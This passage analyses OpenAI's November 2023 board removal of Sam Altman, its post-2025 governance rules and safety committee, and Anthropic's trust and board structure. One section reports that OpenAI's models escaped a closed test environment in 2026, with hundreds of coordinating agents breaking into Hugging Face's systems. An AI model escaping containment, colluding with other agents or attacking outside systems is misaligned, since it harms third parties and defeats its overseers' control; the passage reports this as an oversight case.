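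Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. He also said the process that led to the removals was rushed because the board was inexperienced. None of this shows that the memo was wrong, and Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman in her own testimony. But the directors were about to act on a file that came largely from one executive, and Altman and Brockman, who could have disputed it, did not know it existed.

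### What the board decided, and what it told the two men

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

Altman learned of the decision on a video call with the four directors on Friday. He testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further. He told them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and that "this is a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

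Brockman was not on that call. He wrote on X that he had not known about the meeting (Fortune, 2023), although a chair normally decides when a board meets. The other directors removed him from the board shortly after they dismissed Altman. They kept him as president, but he resigned as soon as he heard the news. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes his public account of the day, in which he wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

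The public announcement referred to "a deliberative review process" and repeated that Altman had not been consistently candid. Musk's complaint, republished by HackerNoon, quotes the announcement and states that Altman lost his board seat as well as his job.

The four directors therefore dismissed Altman from office, appointed Murati, and removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Field's description of the signed document covers Altman's dismissal and Murati's appointment. The form of the board removals is less clear.

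### Meeting, written consent or both?

Published accounts differ on how the board acted. Field describes a document signed on Thursday, while Fortune (2024) wrote that the board had dropped Altman "during a virtual meeting" on Friday. The accounts are compatible if the directors made the decision by signing on Thursday and used Friday's call only to tell Altman. His testimony that it was already too late supports that reading.

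Several facts that would settle the matter are not public, including the bylaws then in force, the document's full wording, any separate decision about the two board seats, and when each decision took effect. The table shows how the possible forms compare with the requirements of the 2016 bylaws and Delaware's default rules, which may not have applied.

| Possible form | What it required | Were four people enough? | Main difficulty |
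|---|---|---|---|
| Special board meeting | 48 hours' notice to all six, a quorum of four, a majority of those present | Yes | Brockman did not know about it |
| Regular board meeting | A date fixed in advance, a quorum of four, a majority of those present | Yes | A chair would normally know the date |
| Written consent of the board alone | Six signatures | No | Altman and Brockman did not sign |
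| Members' consent to remove both men from the board, then board consent | Four signatures, twice | Yes | Both men had to lose their seats first |
| Members' consent to remove both men from the board, then a meeting of the other four | Four signatures, then a majority of those present | Yes | Both men had to lose their seats first |

Under the 2016 bylaws, the six directors had to act as members of the corporation to remove Altman and Brockman as directors, so they could not have done so at either kind of board meeting.

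The two-step route best fits the known facts: four directors signed, they gave no warning, and two others lost their seats. An article reposted by AIPressRoom likewise argued that the four were the majority needed to act "without notice under the initial bylaws". That is correct for removing directors, but four signatures could dismiss the chief executive only after the board had shrunk to four members.

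So the order of events matters. According to Fortune, Brockman lost his board seat after Altman was dismissed. If the decisions also took effect in that order, Brockman was still a director when the board dismissed Altman by written consent, and the consent was at least one signature short. But the two men may have heard of the decisions in a different order from the one in which they took effect. A carefully drafted document could have made the dismissal take effect only after both men had lost their seats.

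If the four instead relied on a special meeting, they had the votes but had not given Brockman notice. They could have fixed this for the dismissal by giving two days' notice. Notice sent at noon on Wednesday would have allowed a vote at noon on Friday, and Altman and Brockman would have lost by four votes to two, provided Sutskever did not change his mind.

That proviso became important over the weekend. By Monday, Sutskever wanted Altman back. If a court had later declared all of Friday's removals void, the board would still have had six members, split three to three. The three who still supported the dismissal could not have passed it again, so a procedural flaw could have permanently undone the decision. Altman returned before anyone had to test the question in court.

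### Five days

After Friday the board consisted of the four directors who had signed. They soon faced pressure from almost everyone else connected with the company. Mollman (2023) reported that the dismissal surprised investors, who raced to reinstate Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

The executive team told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think these qualified.

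The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic over the weekend. According to Sutskever, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Meanwhile, Altman had calls with directors about returning. Murati pushed to rehire him and Brockman in different roles, according to Fortune. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, and issued a statement standing by its decision. Murati apparently refused to sign the statement.

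In 78 text messages that began on Sunday evening, Murati and Altman discussed whether he could return. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new "configuration", which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected. Murati reported that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were convinced that Altman could not be chief executive.

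Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman had jobs at Microsoft by Monday morning. Nadella offered to hire every other OpenAI employee too. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the whole board resigned. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put that at over 90% of the staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

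Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

After Sutskever changed sides, Altman had the support of only one of the board's four directors. The other three, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, were still a quorum and had enough votes to carry a motion. The employees had no vote, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no formal right to overrule the board. Reinstating Altman required three votes, so at least two of the three directors who still opposed him had to agree to it. If the 2016 rules still applied, the outgoing directors, as members, also had to take part in choosing their successors.

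### Why they gave way

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Hundreds of people can rarely leave a company together, but Microsoft was ready to hire them all to work under Altman again. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of the people who made its models.

Some people signed the letter for reasons other than approval of Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, she believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

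The directors had also given their possible supporters very little information. They had refused to explain themselves to Altman, and their announcement contained one vague accusation. Altman and Brockman had a simpler story and told it directly to employees. The memo described specific incidents, but the directors did not publish them, perhaps because that would have exposed their sources.

Murati might have filled that gap. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the board had made her interim chief executive. But Toner testified that Murati told the directors she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati herself was pivotal to doing that, but seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize how much she could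 influence the outcome herself.

Murati, by contrast, testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". In either case, the directors had made her interim chief executive without securing her public support. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

Some of this followed from the procedure. Because the directors acted without warning, they could not find out how staff would react, ask Microsoft what it would do, or hear Altman's answers. The lack of warning also gave their opponents a grievance that did not depend on whether Altman should have been removed. In their letter, employees attacked both "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and the result.

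But a properly called meeting would not have changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and computers, or the staff's loyalty to Altman and willingness to leave. No rule on notice or written consent stopped the four directors from preparing a fuller explanation on Thursday night. They chose to stay silent on Friday, perhaps on legal advice or to protect Murati, and that silence probably hurt them more than any procedural defect in the vote.

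In December 2023 Toner also said that a company lawyer had told her the directors might breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart, and had pressed her to resign. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner regarded this as an intimidation tactic. A charity's directors owe their duties to its mission, so they were not automatically obliged to keep the business alive. But the lawyer's argument was hard to dismiss, because a charity devoted to developing safe AI can do little of that work without researchers.

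### The WilmerHale review

The new board assigned two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to investigate the dismissal, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024 but not a full report.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

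Taylor, who now chaired the board, announced that the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI". Altman regained his board seat.

Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. In May 2024 Toner gave a fuller public account of how Altman had withheld information from the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Zilis, the former director, testified in 2026 that she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

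The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Toner herself had said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not safety. They differ on whether a board that cannot trust its chief executive can still do its job. McCauley expected the stakes for AI safety to rise, and a director who expects that may see dishonesty towards the board as a safety problem even if no particular product is dangerous.

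David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk paid to testify, similarly told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. He was answering questions based on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

WilmerHale's finding that the board acted within its discretion supports the view that it was entitled to dismiss Altman, but does not settle whether the four directors followed a valid procedure. OpenAI's summary of the review contains no finding on whether Brockman was entitled to notice or how many signatures the decision needed.

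### Was secrecy the only way?

The case for secrecy is that the directors could not have dismissed Altman without it. Two of the six were certain to oppose the dismissal, so any one of the other four could stop it. Altman needed to win over only one of them, and Sutskever had recently supported his side on whether Toner should leave the board. Sutskever signed the letter for Altman's return about three days after Altman began fighting openly for his job. With two days' notice, Altman might have changed Sutskever's mind before the vote and kept his job on a three-to-three tie. He could then have tried again to remove Toner. On this view, a board that doubts what its chief executive tells it also cannot be expected to reveal its plans to him.

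Critics of the secrecy can also cite Sutskever's reversal, which came when he saw what the dismissal was doing to the company. If he had learned that on Wednesday, the board might have dropped the plan, waited, or found a better one. Instead, three of the four directors lost their seats, leaving OpenAI without those most willing to challenge Altman. Corporate governance experts were astonished that the chair had been left out. "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" one of them asked Fortune (2023). The board also gave Altman no hearing, though a fair one might have led some employees to accept his dismissal.

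The evidence supports the first view on how to win the vote and the second view on how to make the result last. Secrecy probably preserved the majority until Thursday. But on Friday the directors had no persuasive statement, no committed interim chief executive and no plan for Microsoft. They could have prepared all three secretly, among themselves or with a few trusted advisers.

The board could also have suspended Altman instead of dismissing him, as the Market Basket directors later did with their chief executive. A suspension could have been just as sudden and might have provoked the same revolt. But the board would have had to justify only its wish to investigate, and Sutskever's memo could support that even if unverified. Altman would have had a chance to respond, and the directors could have interviewed the employees named in the memo before deciding whether to dismiss him.

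## OpenAI's rules since October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that moved the power to dismiss its chief executive from the nonprofit's board to the company's board. The nonprofit still chooses the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release. But directors who wanted to dismiss the chief executive, as the board did in November 2023, would now need a different set of votes, possibly on two boards instead of one.

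### Class N stock

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which nobody else holds. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock. The Foundation's board also decides whether to give the stock up.

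The Foundation could sell its 26% equity stake and still control the board, as the campaigner Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation can replace the company's directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the restructuring, says shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of the present nine directors.

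Shareholders would find that vote hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation would need about nine tenths of their combined 74% to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. Even if they won, only the Foundation appoints directors, so it could reappoint the same three people unless the company's certificate forbids it.

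The company needs the Foundation's written approval for several other steps, including changing its mission, selling material assets, issuing more Class N stock and creating most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors.

### Who sits on the two boards

Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board in September. His appointment brought the Foundation's board to eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The last column of the table lists business ties that Not For Private Gain (2026) identified shortly before Christiano's appointment.

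| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Counts in a vote to dismiss the chief executive? | Business tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | No, as an employee | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer through Poe |
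| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Observer only | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer only | No | Joined after the list appeared |

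### Six of eight votes to dismiss the chief executive

Under the bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of its nonemployee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The rule became public in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis of the change by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness.

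Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so only the other eight directors count, and six of them must vote to dismiss him. Any three can block his dismissal by withholding their votes. Before Vélez and Vince joined, there were six nonemployee directors and four votes were enough, the same as a simple majority. A simple majority of the current eight would be five.

The old rule would also require six votes today, a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. Those votes could come from any of the ten directors other than Altman, including Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat at the company. Under the current rule, they must come from the other eight.

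The new rule doesn't always make a dismissal harder. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had only three nonemployee directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and all three wanted Altman out. Under the present rule, two of them would have been enough, and Sutskever's change of mind would not have affected the count. Excluding employees from the vote helps a board dismiss a chief executive when several of the executive's subordinates are directors. When Altman is the only employee on the board, it helps very little, and the two-thirds requirement has a larger effect.

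The rule excludes employees but not directors with business ties. Five of the eight voters have a tie on Not For Private Gain's list, so the other three would need at least three of those five to dismiss Altman. It is hard to predict how such ties would affect a vote. A director whose company is a customer of OpenAI may want stability there, but D'Angelo's company was already both a customer and a competitor in 2023, and he voted to dismiss Altman that year.

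The company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If dismissing a chief executive counts as one of these issues, directors are not allowed to vote against it to protect the share price. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A complaint like the one in 2023, that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, might or might not qualify.

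Without the full text of the bylaws, it is also unclear whether "two-thirds of the nonemployee directors" means two-thirds of all eight or only of those who attend. If only six attended and the rule counted those present, four votes would be enough. It is unclear who can change the rule. The Foundation must approve bylaw amendments that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect it as the holder of Class N stock, but a new threshold for dismissing an officer might not have that effect. If the company's directors can amend the bylaws by simple majority, five of the nine could first lower the threshold and then dismiss Altman.

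### Going through the Foundation

Directors who have fewer than six votes on the company's board can try to use the Foundation's power to replace some of the board's members. The new board would then vote on the chief executive.

The table below shows when this would work. It assumes that everyone attends, that Kolter and Christiano favour dismissal, that Altman opposes it, and that the Foundation follows Delaware's default rule, which requires a majority of the directors present.

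| Nonemployee company directors in favour | Direct vote (6 of 8 needed) | Votes on the Foundation's board (6 of 11 needed) | Opponents to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Passes | 8 | None |
| 5 | Fails | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | Fails | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | Fails | 5, not enough | – |

The indirect route therefore requires four company directors to support a dismissal instead of six, but only if both nonprofit-only directors join them. If five company directors are in favour, only one nonprofit-only director needs to join. If Altman had to leave the Foundation's meeting because of a conflict of interest, ten directors would be present and the motion would still need six votes.

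The Foundation would need replacements who could start immediately. Kolter could not fill a seat, because the chair of the Safety and Security Committee cannot sit on the company's board. Appointing Christiano would leave the Foundation with one nonprofit-only director, but its commitments to both states require two. So it would have to recruit outsiders, who might hesitate to join a board during a dispute.

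Removing opponents without replacing them also lowers the number of votes needed. If the Foundation removed one, seven nonemployee directors would remain, and the five supporters would be just enough. If it removed two, four of the remaining six could pass the motion, but the four supporters would be one short of the default quorum for a nine-seat board. Altman and the remaining opponents could then block the meeting by staying away.

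| Step | Votes needed | Notice | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's board decides to replace company directors | 6 of 11 if all attend; 4 if only the default quorum of 6 does | 48 hours for a special meeting under the 2016 bylaws | The Foundation's current bylaws and conflict policy |
| The Foundation removes and appoints directors as holder of Class N stock | The Foundation alone | None, under Delaware's default rule for written consent by stockholders | Any procedure the company has added |
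| The company's new board votes on the chief executive | 6 of 8 nonemployee directors | Set by the company's bylaws | The notice period, the quorum and the exact wording of the two-thirds rule |

If both boards require 48 hours' notice and the second meeting has to wait for the first, the process takes about four days. Altman would learn of it at the start because he sits on the Foundation's board, and he would still be running the company throughout. In 2023, his supporters needed only five days to reverse a dismissal that had already taken effect.

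The Foundation could shorten this by removing Altman from the company's board along with the directors who oppose his dismissal. He would then have no right to notice of the company's board meeting. If every remaining director supported the dismissal, they could sign a written consent instead of meeting. The Foundation's board could also make its own decision at a regular meeting, which needs no notice, and the company's board could hold a regular meeting soon afterwards.

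Investors might respond by using their own power to remove directors. Suppose six of the eight nonemployee directors supported dismissal and shareholders removed three of the six before the vote. Only three of the remaining five would be in favour, one short of two-thirds. But the Foundation could fill the empty seats immediately, so the removals would mostly just delay the vote.

A weakness of the indirect route is that it depends on directors who sit on both boards. Even if Kolter and Christiano vote in favour, it needs the votes of at least four such directors at a full meeting. They would have to remove colleagues they work with on both boards, and those colleagues would remain directors of the Foundation.

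### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object to the restructuring, and they obtained similar lists of commitments. Several of these commitments affect how the two boards make decisions.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee can sit only on the Foundation's board, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. If management keeps an incident from those directors, this clause does not entitle the chair to hear of it, although other agreements may.

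OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to designate a second Foundation director who would not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet designated anyone. Christiano announced on September 9 that he was joining the Foundation's board, and the Foundation confirmed that he would be only a non-voting observer at the company.

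That meets the Delaware Department of Justice's requirement for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, as there are now two. California's wording is slightly different, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed in October 2025. He qualifies if "current" refers to the end of the year, but if it refers to the signing date, one of the directors serving then should have given up a company seat.

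The two readings would produce different boards. Appointing Christiano from outside left the company's board unchanged and gave the Foundation one more independent vote. If an existing nonemployee director had instead left the company's board without being replaced, seven nonemployee directors would remain and a dismissal would need five votes.

The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes:

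- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

The 21-day notice requirement is much stricter than the notice a Delaware board owes its own directors. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one does not start the 21 days. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day. The attorney general can hire outside experts to review the change and charge the cost to the Foundation. But the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who objects would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

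The list does not include replacing directors or dismissing the chief executive. The 21-day period therefore protects the Foundation's powers without delaying their use.

Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training is meant to ensure that the directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the training had taken place, though it did not expect any. An officer of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company, which is a little odd. An outside lawyer chosen by Kolter and Christiano would have less reason to favor the company.

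### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and releasing models across OpenAI. A contract between the Foundation and the company is meant to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The California Attorney General receives the contract, but the public has not seen it. OpenAI has also not published the September 2024 consent in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers.

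Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and the wait for an answer had delayed the model. He said that nobody had resisted. His account shows that the committee affects releases, but he did not describe a case in which it had to overrule management.

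A harder case arose in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents brought down one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later.

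OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. There is no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, which may matter more than the exact scope of its powers. The models were still in testing, so there was no release to halt. The committee can require other safety measures, and its remit includes development, but it could hardly have stopped a test without knowing about it.

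Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second technical specialist. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think OpenAI or the wider industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

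It is less clear who else is on the committee. According to OpenAI, it included Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Altman when Kolter joined. Not For Private Gain now says it has only part-time board members, which would exclude Altman, the full-time chief executive. Only the chair has to stay off the company's board, so directors who sit on both boards can form a majority of the committee.

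No quorum rule for the committee is public either. If it has five members and follows Delaware's default, two votes could be enough to halt a release.

The published agreements do not give the committee power to dismiss an executive or a director. If management ignored an order to halt a release, the committee could report this to the Foundation's board, which could enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. Kolter and Christiano have only two of the eleven votes on that board. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority. It must give California advance notice of any material change, but the agreement sets no minimum number of days for this notice, though it does for changes to Class N stock.

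### Do overlapping boards make oversight nominal?

Critics think the Foundation's control over the company is mainly nominal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, they will not remove themselves or one another, and the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless".

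The critics also point to the Foundation's lack of staff. By September 2026 it had hired people to run its grant programmes, but it had no chief executive and there was no public sign that it employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role, but he did not mention oversight of the company, the duty that the attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve.

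The Foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success. Its stake was worth roughly $190 billion to $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, and it would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this interest could make the safety committee favour speed over caution.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. Shared directors should also hear of a launch beforehand because they attend the company's meetings, and they can raise a safety concern there before it becomes a dispute between two boards. A nonprofit board with no members inside the company depends on what executives choose to report, as Toner found when ChatGPT launched.

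The overlap is a bigger problem for dismissals than for releases. Kolter's committee can delay a model without asking the full board, and it has done so. Replacing the company's leadership against its board's wishes would require several people to act against their own colleagues, and perhaps to admit that they had approved the decisions they now objected to.

Observer seats could give Foundation directors most of the information that seats on the company's board do, without the divided loyalty. Kolter and Christiano already have such seats. If four more Foundation directors gave up their votes at the company and became observers, six of the eleven would serve only the Foundation. Those six could replace the company's directors without the support of anyone who sat on its board.

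### Should the law require a safety committee?

OpenAI's committee exists because its board created it and two attorneys general insisted that OpenAI keep it. They had that leverage because a charity controlled the business, so a developer that has never been a charity faces no comparable pressure.

Fan and Nguyen would close this gap with a law that requires AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. They propose this as a corporate solution, after reviewing a federal executive order, a Senate policy plan, and lawsuits against AI startups and the large technology companies that back them. Unlike a lawsuit, which usually follows the harm, a committee inside the company can act before a release.

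OpenAI's experience suggests that such a law would need to do more than require a committee. A company could meet that requirement with a committee that has two busy directors, a quorum of two and no right to hear about incidents. The law could set a minimum committee size, provide for alternates, and require management to report serious incidents directly to the committee. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the committee could stop a release or only advise against it. Detailed rules might suit a large developer better than a startup with three directors, so lawmakers might apply them only to companies above a certain size.

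### Rules that a stock-market listing could change

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing. It had not decided on the timing and said "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would go public in 2027 or sooner.

The confidential draft may contain newer rules than those that emerged at the trial. A public version would normally include the company's certificate and bylaws, which should show how the company counts two-thirds, how much notice directors receive and who can amend the rule on dismissal.

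A listing would bring in new shareholders, who could take part in any two-thirds vote to remove directors, but it would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would have to approve most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors, and it would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any material reduction in its Class N rights. The committee's approval right comes from a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this contract would survive the listing too.

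## Anthropic's trust and board

None of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sit on the company's board, whereas most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. Anthropic's trustees would therefore not have to vote against fellow board members. But they learn about the company second-hand, and to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they need directors who are willing to do it.

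Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and announced on November 20 that this initial public offering (IPO) had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The IPO plans also included two new kinds of voting stock, one for founders and one for employees, and both affect what the trust can do.

### From the trustees to the chief executive

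The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a trustee who loses the others' confidence can be replaced within a year without being formally removed.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four people who held seats in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government. The fifth seat was empty.

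Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, but its founders helped select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust agreement, not the corporation statute, governs how the trustees make decisions. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, so a majority is three whether the rule counts sitting trustees or all seats. If the four split evenly, the company's existing directors would stay in place.

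The trust's single share of Class T stock lets it choose most of the directors but gives it no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing, the S-1, explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive.

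Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board. She also sits on its nominating and governance committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as one because the trust has so much power over the board. The exemption lets an executive help oversee nominations, although the trust still decides who fills its own seats.

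### The vacant seat and the tie-break

In a post from October 7, 2026, loops set out who the seven board members were and who had elected them. The IPO changed who elects three of the seven.

| Seats | Who elected them before the IPO | Who elects them under the S-1 | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
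| 2 | Common stockholders | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes going to the founders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred stockholders | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes going to the founders | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy arose in May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. More than four months later, the trust had not replaced him. Under Delaware's default rules, the three other directors the trust had elected could have filled the seat themselves, but they had not.

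A board of six directors could tie. According to loops, the certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The table shows how this could have worked if the trust's three directors had voted one way and the Amodeis and Razavi the other. It assumes Delaware's default rule, which requires a majority of the directors present. There is no evidence that the directors usually divide like this.

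| Motion | For | Against | Result without a tie-break | Result with the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release, as the trust's directors want | 3 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Approve a release, as the chief executive wants | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who votes | 3 | 3 | Fails | Fails, since he has a conflict and cannot break the tie |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who has left the room | 3 | 2 | Passes | Passes |

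In a vote on his own dismissal, the chief executive would lose the tie-break but would not need it. Whether he had to leave the room would matter much more, as the last row shows. If his sister also had to leave because of the family connection, the motion would pass by three votes to one. Four directors would be present, exactly the default quorum for a seven-seat board.

Under that quorum, the vacancy also limited the trust's directors' ability to meet. If the Amodeis and Razavi had stayed away, the trust's three directors could not have held a valid meeting. A fourth would let the trust's directors meet and decide alone, but only if all four attended. If one of them missed a meeting that everyone else attended, the vote could again split three to three.

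The tie-break comes from the certificate in force before the IPO, which Anthropic had to amend to create the new classes of stock. If the amendment also removed the tie-break, a tied motion now fails no matter who supports it.

### The founders' share

Under Anthropic's S-1, the Founder LLC, whose members are the Amodeis and five other co-founders, receives a single share of Class F stock. The share has no economic value, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more shares to the public cannot dilute that percentage.

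A majority of the Founder LLC's members decides how it votes, so any four of the seven founders can control the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The number needed falls as founders leave, to three when five members remain and two when three remain. The share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

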